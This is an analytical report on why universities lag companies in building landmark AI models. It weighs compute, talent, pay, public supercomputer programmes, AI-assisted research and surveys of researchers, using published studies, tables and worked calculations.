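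In 2022, the Tsinghua and BLOOM teams had similar amounts of compute. Three years later, the Tsinghua group was competing with the leading companies, using a final training run that a public supercomputer could have handled. By then, its work had moved into a company, which gave it investors, permanent staff, compute for experiments and a commercial reason to improve its models every few months. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these advantages, but it does suggest that academics can build leading models if they work the way companies do.

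### Sharing a machine among many projects

Public supercomputers usually serve hundreds of projects at a time. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began in January 2024, combined time on existing government machines with contributions from companies. A federal task force had proposed a much larger programme costing $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation has since offered up to $35 million over five years for an operations centre to run the resource after the pilot. That would be enough to rent the GPUs for two to four training runs like Apertus's, but the money is meant for coordinating machines that others provide.

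A small share of a supercomputer is enough for many researchers. Participants in a workshop for the National Science Foundation wrote in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) that pre-training large models takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, partly because some attempts fail. But they also saw a significant need for projects that use a few GPUs in a single machine.

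The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has enough chips for either purpose. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) puts the cost of Isambard-AI at £225 million. A team with all of Isambard-AI could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in about three weeks and Apertus's in less than seven.

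The main ways of applying for time do not allow this. First-time users can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, which is enough to run fewer than five GPUs continuously. Startup Networks' *AIRR compute opportunity AI for Science* describes a call for larger projects, which could apply for 200,000 to 1,000,000 GPU-hours over six months. The maximum is slightly less than BLOOM used and about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used. The call also provides no funding, so groups cannot use the award to hire engineers.

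Harvard has similar limits on its largest AI cluster, at the Kempner Institute, where 808 of the 1,144 GPUs are H100s or H200s. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026), the standard rules allow each user 16 GPUs at once and each account 96. With 96 GPUs as fast as DeepSeek's, a research group would need more than three years to train DeepSeek-V3. With all 1,144, it would need about three and a half months, and nearly everyone else would have to stop using the cluster.

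Dividing a machine this way makes sense for a university. Suppose that a project's output grows with the square root of its compute, as it does in the toy formula when staff numbers are fixed. If 400 projects share a machine equally, they produce 20 times as much in total as one project with the whole machine, but each produces only a twentieth as much as that single project would. A programme that spreads compute widely can therefore be very good for science and still produce no landmark models.

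The Harvard Crimson reports that Harvard is considering spending about $25 million, or around $22,000 per GPU, on a second cluster of similar size, which would roughly double its AI capacity. If the GPUs ran constantly for three years, each would cost about 84 cents an hour before electricity and staff, much less than renting. Bernardo Sabatini, who co-directs the Kempner Institute, called demand at Harvard "essentially infinite" and said the new cluster would allow large projects that last months.

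### The evaluation of the British programme

In November 2026, the UK government published an evaluation of AIRR's first phase, written by the consultancy London Economics. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that researchers at 43 British universities ran 414 projects on the machines. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits were worth the effort of getting access. About two-fifths of all users, including those in companies and the public sector, said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

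These answers cannot establish how much difference the machines made. The users had applied because they expected to benefit, and without access some would have found other compute or done different but equally valuable work. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with similar researchers who had no access, and Salmon mentions no comparison group. The title describes the study as a baseline evaluation, so its main purpose may be to record a starting point for later studies.

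A companion report estimates that the UK's AI compute investments will return £6 for every £1 of public money. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the investments, and a survey of users is a weak basis for that assumption.

The finding on demand is more informative. AIRR had enough capacity for everyone who wanted to use it during the period that London Economics studied. If a lack of chips were the only constraint on British researchers, they should have filled the machines at once. Research groups may have lacked people who could use such a system, or the application process and limits on awards may have reduced demand. New systems also take time to attract users.

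London Economics found signs that capacity was beginning to constrain demand as the government gave start-ups more computing time. A shortage could make a better evaluation possible. Boudou and McKeon were able to measure the effect of American supercomputers because a shortage had forced cuts that had little to do with a project's merit. If AIRR now has to turn down good proposals, the government could compare researchers who narrowly won time with those who narrowly missed it, or choose at random among proposals of equal quality.

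Another government study, by the consultancy Technopolis, forecasts demand, but its figures are hard to believe. According to Salmon, the study estimates current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and finds that national facilities meet about 15% of it. The lower figure would keep about 3.8 million H100s busy all year. Meeting 15% of that would take more than 560,000 H100s, but AIRR's two machines have about 6,500 chips between them. Either the figures contain an error or they measure something other than actual use. The forecast of 1.1 trillion hours by 2031 starts from the same figures, so it is no more reliable.

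### Public and private spending

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises up to £2 billion for public compute, including more than £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twentyfold by 2030. It also reports £44 billion of private investment in British AI data centres in 12 months. Comparing these figures exaggerates the gap in research compute, because much of the private capacity will serve customers. The gap is still large when only research spending is counted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, nearly twice what the UK has promised over several years.

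The gap in chips is even larger. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. Isambard-AI has about 1/3,000 of that, and the Kempner Institute has about 1/15,000. To expand twentyfold in five years, AIRR would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, while world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both rates continued for five years, AIRR's share of world AI compute would fall to about a twentieth of its current level.

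But the UK may not need to keep up with the largest companies. Olson describes its goal as AI that a bank or an oil company could use if it lost access to an American model. In June 2026, the White House briefly barred foreign users from two of Anthropic's advanced models. A model on the scale of Apertus or DeepSeek-V3 might be good enough for many such users, and Isambard-AI is large enough to train one. The government would have to give one team the whole machine for several weeks, and probably much more time for the experiments beforehand.

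## The hiring of university AI researchers by companies

A university that gets a supercomputer still needs people who can use it, and companies have been hiring those people for more than twenty years. Each researcher who moves can widen the gap by both weakening a university and strengthening a company. When Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's start-up in 2013, it was paying for the knowledge of the three people behind AlexNet, whose equipment had cost about $1,000.

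The talent explanation is strongest when it is about which researchers leave universities rather than how many. Suppose that universities employ 1,000 researchers, 20 of whom could produce a landmark result. If companies hire 30 of the 1,000, including 15 of those 20, universities lose 3% of their researchers but 75% of those who could produce a landmark result.

In *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex to trace researchers' careers. They found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry, and that many went to the largest technology firms.

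Departures may also harm the students left behind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. They report that students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. They think the most likely reason is that the founders had learned less about AI. This is good evidence for the talent explanation, because a graduate who starts a company no longer depends on the university's chips. However, some of the best students may have followed their professors into companies instead of founding start-ups.

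### Employment and pay records

Most studies of these moves infer a researcher's employer from the affiliation printed on papers, so they lose track of people who stop publishing. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked authors to the US Census Bureau's employment and pay records, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, including those who stopped publishing.

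The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but both categories are broad. "Industry" covers every employer outside higher education, including hospitals. An "AI researcher" is anyone who has published at least one paper and whose most common field is AI or a related subject such as data science. A former student who wrote one AI paper and then became a programmer therefore counts as an AI researcher in industry.

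The number of AI researchers at universities did not fall. The shares below are calculated from the appendix's rounded counts for five-year periods. The first period starts in 2001 and the last covers only 2020 and 2021.

| Period beginning | In industry | In academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,500 | 3,800 | 48% |
| 2005 | 6,900 | 6,000 | 53% |
| 2010 | 12,000 | 8,200 | 59% |
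| 2015 | 20,000 | 11,000 | 65% |
| 2020 | 22,500 | 12,000 | 65% |

People who worked in both sectors during a period appear in both columns, so these shares differ slightly from the yearly shares. The academic workforce roughly tripled, while the industry workforce grew more than sixfold.

Pay changed far more at the top than in the middle. The next table shows how much a researcher had to earn, in 2015 dollars, to be in the top 1% or top 10% of each sector.

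| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, top 1% | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia, top 1% | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Industry, top 10% | $236,300 | $517,300 |
| Academia, top 10% | $183,500 | $185,700 |

At the top 1%, the pay gap between companies and universities in AI grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million. Among scientists in all fields, the gap grew by only 75%. The true gap in AI is probably larger, because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

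The share of academics under 40 moving to industry each year also rose, from 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. If nobody returned, about half of a group of young academics would leave within ten years at the 2021 rate, compared with 36% at the 2010 rate. Some do return, but about 70% of those who leave are still in industry five years later.

### New PhDs

Companies hire many AI researchers straight out of their PhDs. Researchers at MIT and Virginia Tech found that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. They also found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006, far faster than the number of computer science research faculty had grown.

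Where new PhDs go to work has since changed. Stanford HAI publishes yearly figures on this from a survey of departments in the United States and Canada. The shares below exclude graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in other situations.

| Year | To industry | To academia | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 67% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
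| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

Stanford HAI's data show that the number of graduates going to industry has stayed flat since 2022, while the share has fallen by 12 percentage points. Nearly all of the additional graduates took academic jobs. Stanford HAI's summary mistakenly says that the share "has stayed flat".

Universities absorbed the growth in new PhDs between 2022 and 2024, which Stanford HAI argues challenges the idea of a brain drain. It does so only partly, because companies hired as many new PhDs in 2024 as in 2022. An academic job may also be a temporary postdoctoral position, and its holder can still leave a few years later. It is also unclear from these numbers whether the strongest graduates stayed.

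The survey also covers a small part of the field. *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* (Sternlicht, 2025) reports that 4,854 people earned AI-relevant PhDs in mathematics and computer science from US universities in 2022. The survey counted only 362 new AI PhDs with jobs that year, so its definition must be much narrower.

### Whether the timing fits

Much of the move to industry came too early for large training runs to explain it. The share of new PhDs going into industry rose from 21% to 49% by 2010, two years before AlexNet, and reached 67% in 2016, the year before the Transformer. In Akcigit and colleagues' counts, about 11 of the 17 percentage points of growth in industry's share came by the early 2010s. Training runs that cost millions of dollars arrived with GPT-3 in 2020. Companies that hired AI researchers in 2005 wanted them for search, advertising and other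 software, and a university department with more chips would probably not have kept them.

But this timing also fits poorly with the talent explanation. The university share of the most compute-intensive notable models fell by about 55 percentage points between the early 2010s and the early 2020s. Over roughly the same period, the academic share of American AI researchers fell only from 41% to 35%. The comparison is rough because the model figures are worldwide, but a six-point drop in the share of researchers cannot explain so large a drop in the share of models. Either companies hired an unusually large share of the best researchers, or something besides hiring made the difference.

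The later data fit the compute explanation better. Akcigit and colleagues find that top pay in industry began to rise sharply around 2012, and that after 2017 young academics moved more often to "incumbents", which are firms more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of these moves rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues link the increase to the Transformer, which gave an advantage to organisations with large amounts of data and compute.

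The age limit makes the second turning point less certain. Google was founded in 1998, so it would have become an incumbent in 2018 if the Census Bureau counts a firm's age from its founding. Some of the apparent shift towards incumbents could then be moves to Google that would earlier have counted as moves to a younger firm. Reclassification cannot explain everything, because the total rate of departure also rose, but it could explain why the rise appears only among older firms.

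### What changes after a move

Akcigit and colleagues also measured what researchers produced after joining companies. They compared people who moved from a university to industry with people of the same age, in the same field and the same year, who moved from one university to another. A comparison with academics who stayed put would have been misleading, because people who change jobs may already be more ambitious, or less successful, than those who don't.

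Suppose researchers who join companies go from 2 papers a year to 0.8, while those who change universities go from 3 to 3.4. The first group's output falls to 40% of its earlier level, and the second's rises to 113%. Dividing 0.40 by 1.13 gives 0.35, so the estimated effect of joining a company is a 65% fall in papers.

Akcigit and colleagues found that three years after researchers moved from a university to a company, their chance of publishing anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points, from 65%. Their patents rose by 530%, and their pay rose by 63% more than it did for researchers who changed universities.

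The 530% increase in patents amounts to only about one extra patent every three years, because these researchers had averaged 0.06 patents a year before moving. They also published about 1.4 fewer papers a year after the move. The patent estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with anything from about twice to 18 times the earlier rate.

The two groups had followed similar trends before they moved, but at different levels. Two years before moving, the researchers who would join companies earned about 37% less than those who would change universities, and they published 2.1 papers a year compared with 3.4. Many of those who joined companies were probably in junior posts. Some may have left because they could not get a professorship, in which case their publications might have declined anyway.

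The study also required researchers to have spent four years in academia before the move and four years outside it afterwards, which excludes people who joined a company straight after their PhD and those who soon returned. It covers moves between 2004 and 2018, so it does not show what happened to researchers who left later, when training runs became most expensive.

### Why publications hide the move

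If researchers publish 65% less after joining a company, a count of papers will miss much of their work. In Akcigit and colleagues' own data, for example, industry's share of AI researchers rose by 20 percentage points between the early 2000s and 2019, but its share of AI papers rose by only five, from 27% to 32%.

These figures imply that the average industry researcher published about 40% as many papers as the average academic at the start of the period and 22% as many at the end. If the ratio had stayed at 40%, industry would have produced about 46% of the papers. Paper counts alone would therefore have shown little of the movement of researchers to companies.

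Measures of quality have a similar problem. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work became less novel and had less impact after they moved to industry. Commercial priorities may have caused this, but the measures could also fall because companies keep some research secret. Suppose a researcher completes four projects, and papers on them would receive 100, 20, 10 and 10 citations, an average of 35. If the company keeps the best project secret, the average falls to about 13, even though the research is the same.

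A researcher who files more patents after joining a company is not necessarily producing more new ideas. *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compared 17,783 papers and 25,305 US patents on language processing, scoring each by how unusual its combination of methods, tools, datasets and measures was. Academic work was more novel than company work, especially in patents. But the study could score only what companies chose to reveal, so it missed any training methods they kept secret.

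Data on companies' secret work is lacking, so a fall in publications is not evidence that talent goes to waste there. For the same reason, nobody can show from these records that the people who left universities went on to produce the landmark models.

### Whether researchers move for pay or for compute

Compute can raise pay, so the two are not really separate reasons for moving. In the toy formula, where quality is C^0.5 × L^0.5, one more researcher adds

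0.5 × (C / L)^0.5

to quality. If a company has 100 times as much compute per researcher as a university, a new recruit adds ten times as much there. The company can therefore afford a much higher salary, even if the recruit cares only about money and never thinks about chips. Part of the pay gap that Akcigit and colleagues measured may be a result of the compute divide. Another part may simply reflect large profits and the wish to keep good people away from rivals.

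For the master's dissertation *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), Sam Work interviewed 12 machine learning researchers in the United States, Canada and Britain. People in both universities and companies gave freedom and choice as their main reasons for working where they did. For those in companies, this often meant freedom from applying for grants. One of them felt that the pressure to publish and win funding had steered their research more than company interests did.

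Some interviewees said that certain kinds of research required compute and data. One said that companies had both "on a scale that you just can't build in academia". Others in industry saw this as less of an advantage because they still had to prove their results on public datasets. Some valued the chance to work with research engineers, which fits the organisational explanation, as does DeepMind's protein team.

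One interviewee had moved from a rich company to a university after the company closed a whole research group. They had far fewer resources at the university but could decide how to use them, whereas at the company they had been able to get almost anything by asking the boss. Half of the interviewees said there were too few academic posts for everyone who wanted one, which would push people into companies even if pay and compute were equal.

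Twelve people who recommended one another are not a representative sample of the field, and they gave their views in 2016, before the most expensive training runs. Most of them expected the hiring to be cyclical and thought many researchers would return to universities once companies lost interest, but companies have remained interested.

By 2025, university department heads talked mostly about pay. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at the University of Chicago, told Sternlicht, "The biggest thing to me is the salaries." One of his students had left the PhD programme for a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Larry Birnbaum of Northwestern University said company researchers could earn up to five times a professor's salary, which averages $155,000.

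Department heads may overstate the role of pay, because salary is the easiest part of a rival's offer for them to see. Johns Hopkins University received hundreds of applications when it set out to hire more than 100 professors for a new data science and AI institute. Many qualified people evidently still want academic jobs at academic salaries.

Companies can now also offer researchers access to unreleased models. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, written with Bharat Chandar, describes colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas, and points out that researchers inside the labs use models months ahead of those available to the public. A university could in principle match a salary or build a cluster, but it cannot get an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

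Some academics get access to company resources without leaving their universities. Akcigit and colleagues found that 11.5% of academic AI researchers held a second job between 2017 and 2021, up from 9.9% in earlier years, while the rate among all scientists hardly changed. These figures exclude most consulting. Anasse Bari of New York University told Sternlicht that joint appointments have since declined because companies pay millions for full-time commitment, though other professors disagreed.

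None of this evidence shows how many researchers would have stayed if universities had given them more compute. The cuts to American supercomputer awards that Boudou and McKeon studied could provide a better test if someone checked whether the academics with the largest cuts were more likely to leave for companies. Until then, the most likely account is that jobs, pay and freedom first drew people to companies, and that compute later made those jobs better paid and more attractive.

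### AI systems that do research work

Talent and compute become harder to separate when AI systems do research. These systems run on chips, so a company can get more research labour by buying more compute, without hiring anyone.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's data on benchmarks, staffing and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

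That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

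*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause of the speed-up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If this is right, Anthropic has begun to use compute for work that would otherwise have required scarce researchers.

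Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that the 80% gives AI too much credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more of it. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

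If AI doubles the amount of research labour and R&D compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. To double the speed of progress without extra compute, AI would have to multiply labour by 3.5.

Tadepalli therefore puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the post, gives the split as 44% for AI, 36% for R&D compute and 20% for everything else. It also notes that METR ruled out training compute, but not R&D compute, as the cause.

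The argument depends on how easily Anthropic can get more chips. If it has to take them from paying customers, each extra unit of compute will cost more than the last, and Anthropic will expand its experiments by less than Tadepalli assumes. AI's share of the gain would then be higher. The figures also depend on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, one could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain.

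Anthropic's safety policy requires it to distinguish progress caused by AI from progress caused by growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, provided that the cause is plausibly AI. Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

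AI has replaced some kinds of research labour more than others. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on writing code. That would make good programmers less scarce and people with good ideas more valuable, so companies may compete harder for a few leading researchers while needing fewer other researchers.

Frazier's essay cites OpenAI's figure that AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its median researcher. If a day of AI work were as useful as a day of human work, total labour would be about four times as large, which would double quality in the toy formula. The real gain is probably smaller, because people tend to give agents extra tasks they would not have thought worth doing themselves.

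Universities can rent AI labour too, at least from public models. Whether that helps them catch up with companies depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose a university and a company have the same number of researchers, but the company has 100 times as much compute for experiments, and AI gives both ten times as much research labour.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Company's lead before | Company's lead after |
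|---|---|---|
| 1 (the toy formula) | 10 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times |

When σ is 0.5, the university's quality rises by only 82%, because it lacks the compute to test most of its new ideas. The company's quality rises ninefold, because a shortage of researchers had been limiting it. Cheap research labour could therefore leave universities further behind than they were when companies had to hire every researcher.

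## What AI researchers say limits their work

Employment and pay records show where AI researchers went but not what limits their work, which several surveys have asked them about. In the most detailed survey, researchers ranked people ahead of compute as a limit on their work, and academics reported using about as much compute as company researchers. Both results seem to conflict with the large hardware gap between university and company papers at NeurIPS. The questions asked and the mix of people who answered explain much of this apparent conflict.

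### The Georgetown survey

Rebecca Gelles and three colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran the survey behind *Resource Democratization* in mid-2022. They found email addresses for 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021, and used LinkedIn to identify another 3,894 people in technical AI jobs at companies. The survey drew 410 complete and 123 partial responses, so if they wrote to everyone on the list, fewer than 2% replied. Of those who finished, 274 worked at universities, 120 at companies and 14 in government.

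Respondents described the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field and the one that had used the most compute. For 67% of them, these were the same project. Respondents also answered questions about budgets and AI progress in general.

| Question | People | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
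| First priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Strongly agree that it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 44% | 40% |

Respondents rated talent highest for their own projects but compute highest for the field as a whole. They expected compute's role to shrink, and 53% strongly agreed that better algorithms would drive AI advances over the next decade. Leading developers evidently expected otherwise, since they have kept increasing the compute in their largest training runs about fivefold a year.

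Respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. Still, over the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute, and 57% had turned down at least one for that reason.

Gelles and colleagues found no significant difference between academics and company researchers in the GPU-hours used by their most compute-intensive project. Academics spent significantly less on compute, but many use machines that their university has already paid for, so they may count the cost as zero.

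There were two main exceptions. Academics were more likely than company researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it over the past two years. In both sectors, the people who used the most compute worried most about having enough of it to contribute to AI research in the next decade, and academics with very heavy use were the most worried. CSET adds that heavy users were also more likely to say they would put compute first if they had a larger budget.

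### What "important" measures

Ninety percent of respondents called skill and knowledge important, which is unsurprising because every research project needs them. The rating does not measure whether a project had too few skilled people.

The question about a doubled budget is a better test of whether compute is the binding constraint, because researchers had to say what they would buy next. Their answers suggest that about half (52%) would hire people. However, that figure combines two of the survey's options, hiring researchers and hiring programmers or engineers, while compute was a single option.

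Doubling a small budget is also not enough to train a landmark model. If a university group spends $300,000 a year, another $300,000 would buy at most 200,000 GPU-hours at $1.50 each, about a fourteenth of what DeepSeek-V3's final training took. The group would sensibly hire somebody instead. It might answer very differently if offered a hundred times its present compute.

When asked separately which resources would be useful for the government to provide, respondents chose grants most often (325 votes), followed by compute (268), data (238) and technical staff (148). Compute ranked above data, although a lack of data had stopped more projects. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers prefer resources they can use flexibly. A GPU can serve almost any project, while a government dataset may suit only a few.

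### What academics can train on their own GPUs

For *$100K or 100 Days*, Apoorv Khandelwal and six colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in April 2024 about the hardware they had. About 60% were PhD students, and the typical respondent had four GPUs. The team then measured what such hardware could do.

These academics were less content than the Georgetown results might suggest. On a scale of 1 to 5, 66% rated their access to GPUs 3 or lower, where 3 meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and 41% could not spread a job across several machines. Only 17% had used their GPUs to pre-train models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. But the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and people unhappy with their GPUs may have been more likely to respond.

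The team then timed short stretches of training and calculated how long full runs would take. The table shows the results for Pythia, a family of open language models, with the fastest settings the team found.

| Pythia model | Training compute | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP | 12 days | 3 days |
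| 1 billion | 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 71 days | 15 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 170 days | 32 days |

A patient academic group can therefore train a billion-parameter model, which many academics assume is impossible. But these models date from 2023, and newer ones are trained on far more text. OLMo-1B, for example, was trained on ten times as many tokens as the Pythia model of the same size, so training a similar model would take about half a year on four A100s. Even the largest model in the table needs only about 1/250 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

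Part of the compute shortage comes from a lack of know-how. With default settings, the billion-parameter model would take 41 days to train on four A100s, compared with 18 with the best settings, and the two largest models would not run at all. The original developers used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days, compared with 72 for the 18-day run. Khandelwal and colleagues published their software so that others could find good settings in a few hours. An engineer who knew these techniques could have helped a group with four GPUs as much as doubling its number of GPUs.

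Universities also tend to own their hardware because it costs less than renting. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, against about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. But ownership makes it difficult to run one large experiment. Eight GPUs provide as many GPU-hours over five years as 800 GPUs do in 18 days, but a group that owns eight cannot run 800 at once.

### GPUs in published papers

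Few papers on foundation models involve training one from scratch. Hao and colleagues found 5,889 papers about foundation models among the 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. About 13% of the foundation-model papers dealt mainly with pre-training, while 36% adapted trained models and 49% studied how models perform in use. Meta's open-weight Llama models were used most often.

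This helps explain why the median paper used only four GPUs. The mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Papers on pre-training reported significantly more GPUs than the others. The surveyed projects had a median length of 123 days, and four GPUs running continuously for that long would provide about 11,800 GPU-hours, worth $18,000 to $35,000. That is roughly the upper limit for a typical project, since GPUs are seldom busy all the time.

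The evidence is much less clear than Hao and colleagues suggest when they conclude that more compute makes publication in leading venues more likely. They could compare accepted and rejected papers only at ICLR, the only one of the eight conferences that releases its rejections. Rejected papers had fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. Well-equipped institutions also tend to have well-known researchers and good networks, which could help a paper regardless of its hardware.

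The evidence on citations is somewhat better. Citations correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with their combined speed. But after adjusting for year, venue, topic and team size, Chen and colleagues found that GPU capability explained only about 0.4% of the variation in papers' citation ranks. The fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of all reported GPU capability each year between 2020 and 2023, but only 27% to 32% of the citations.

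All these results depend on poor records. The language model that Hao and colleagues used to search the papers also missed many GPU counts, so their reporting rate of 16.5% is probably too low. For the 312 papers in the survey, the model found 116 counts, two researchers who read the same papers found 172, and the papers' own authors could supply 288.

The share of language processing papers that reported the type and number of GPUs they used rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. But few report how long the GPUs ran, and a paper that uses a company's model over the internet may report no hardware.

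### Typical researchers and extreme ones

The Georgetown survey can be consistent with the gap at NeurIPS because the two used different populations, units and statistics. The Georgetown sample included people in robotics and other fields where many projects need little compute, and 17 of its company researchers worked at firms with fewer than 50 employees. The NeurIPS comparison covered only papers at one leading machine learning conference.

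The two studies also measured different things. The NeurIPS comparison used hardware speed, while the Georgetown survey counted GPU-hours. An A100 can do more than four times as many operations in an hour as an RTX 3090, a gaming card common in universities, but an hour on either counts as one GPU-hour. Survey respondents chose from ranges, the highest being "more than 500,000 GPU-hours", so someone who had used 600,000 would have given the same answer as someone who had used 60 million.

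Comparing medians can hide a large gap in compute between universities and companies. Suppose that 100 academics have four GPUs each, while at a company 95 researchers have four each and another five have 1,000 each. The median is four in both groups, but the company has more than 13 times as many GPUs in total, and its five best-equipped researchers can attempt work that none of the academics can.

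*Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) analysed a July 2021 survey of 312 language-processing researchers, of whom 229 said how many GPUs they could use. Fifteen of them had access to more than 100 each, and together they had 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported. They averaged about 640 each, compared with fewer than eight for the other 214.

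No two job groups differed significantly in their number of GPUs, but researchers at large companies were the most likely to be outliers. Lee and colleagues concluded that they had evidence of a few extreme cases, but not of a general advantage for industry. However, those few cases are the ones that matter for landmark models. The average company researcher may have little more hardware than the average academic even if nearly everyone who can train a frontier model works at a company.

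Compute shortages interfere with ordinary research more often than the averages suggest. In the same survey, 57% of respondents said a lack of compute had prevented them from running an important experiment in the past year, and 34% said it often or always stopped them from reproducing earlier results. Students had significantly more trouble with this than researchers at large companies. About 30% of respondents had received requests from peer reviewers for experiments they could not afford.

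### Choosing projects that fit the budget

Researchers rarely plan projects they know they cannot run. One respondent to the Georgetown survey wanted more compute but wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of work in such areas. This researcher could truthfully report that compute seldom stops a project, even though it has determined which projects they consider.

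Suppose that 30 of 100 academics want to train large models but cannot get the compute. Twenty change topic, six join companies, and four continue without enough compute. A later survey of the 94 remaining academics would find that about 4% lack the compute for their projects, although the shortage changed the careers or research of 30. The Georgetown finding about heavy users is consistent with this account, because heavy users are the people who have not switched to work that needs less compute. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that people who need more compute worry more about running out of it.

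The survey offers some evidence against a large exodus. According to CSET, most academics did not name compute as a major factor that could make them leave for industry. But these respondents had stayed in academia, and those among them who used more compute were more likely to consider it an important reason to leave. Answers from current academics therefore cannot show how many of their former colleagues left to get more compute.

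Papers show signs that researchers are adapting to limited compute. Leading language-processing conferences now require authors to include a section on limitations. *What Limits Us?* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 16,067 of these sections. The share in which authors said they had tested only certain sizes or families of models, often for lack of compute, rose from 11.0% in 2022 to 17.5% in 2025. Presumably, some of these authors would have used larger models if they could.

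The same study shows why complaints are a poor measure of how much compute people have. High resource requirements appeared in 19.3% of papers written entirely at large companies and in 19.7% of papers with no large-company author. This category also covers methods that would take others a lot of resources to use, so it does not only measure the authors' own shortages. Similar rates of complaint are compatible with very unequal hardware, because a researcher with 1,000 GPUs can plan an experiment that needs 2,000, just as a student with four can plan one that needs eight.

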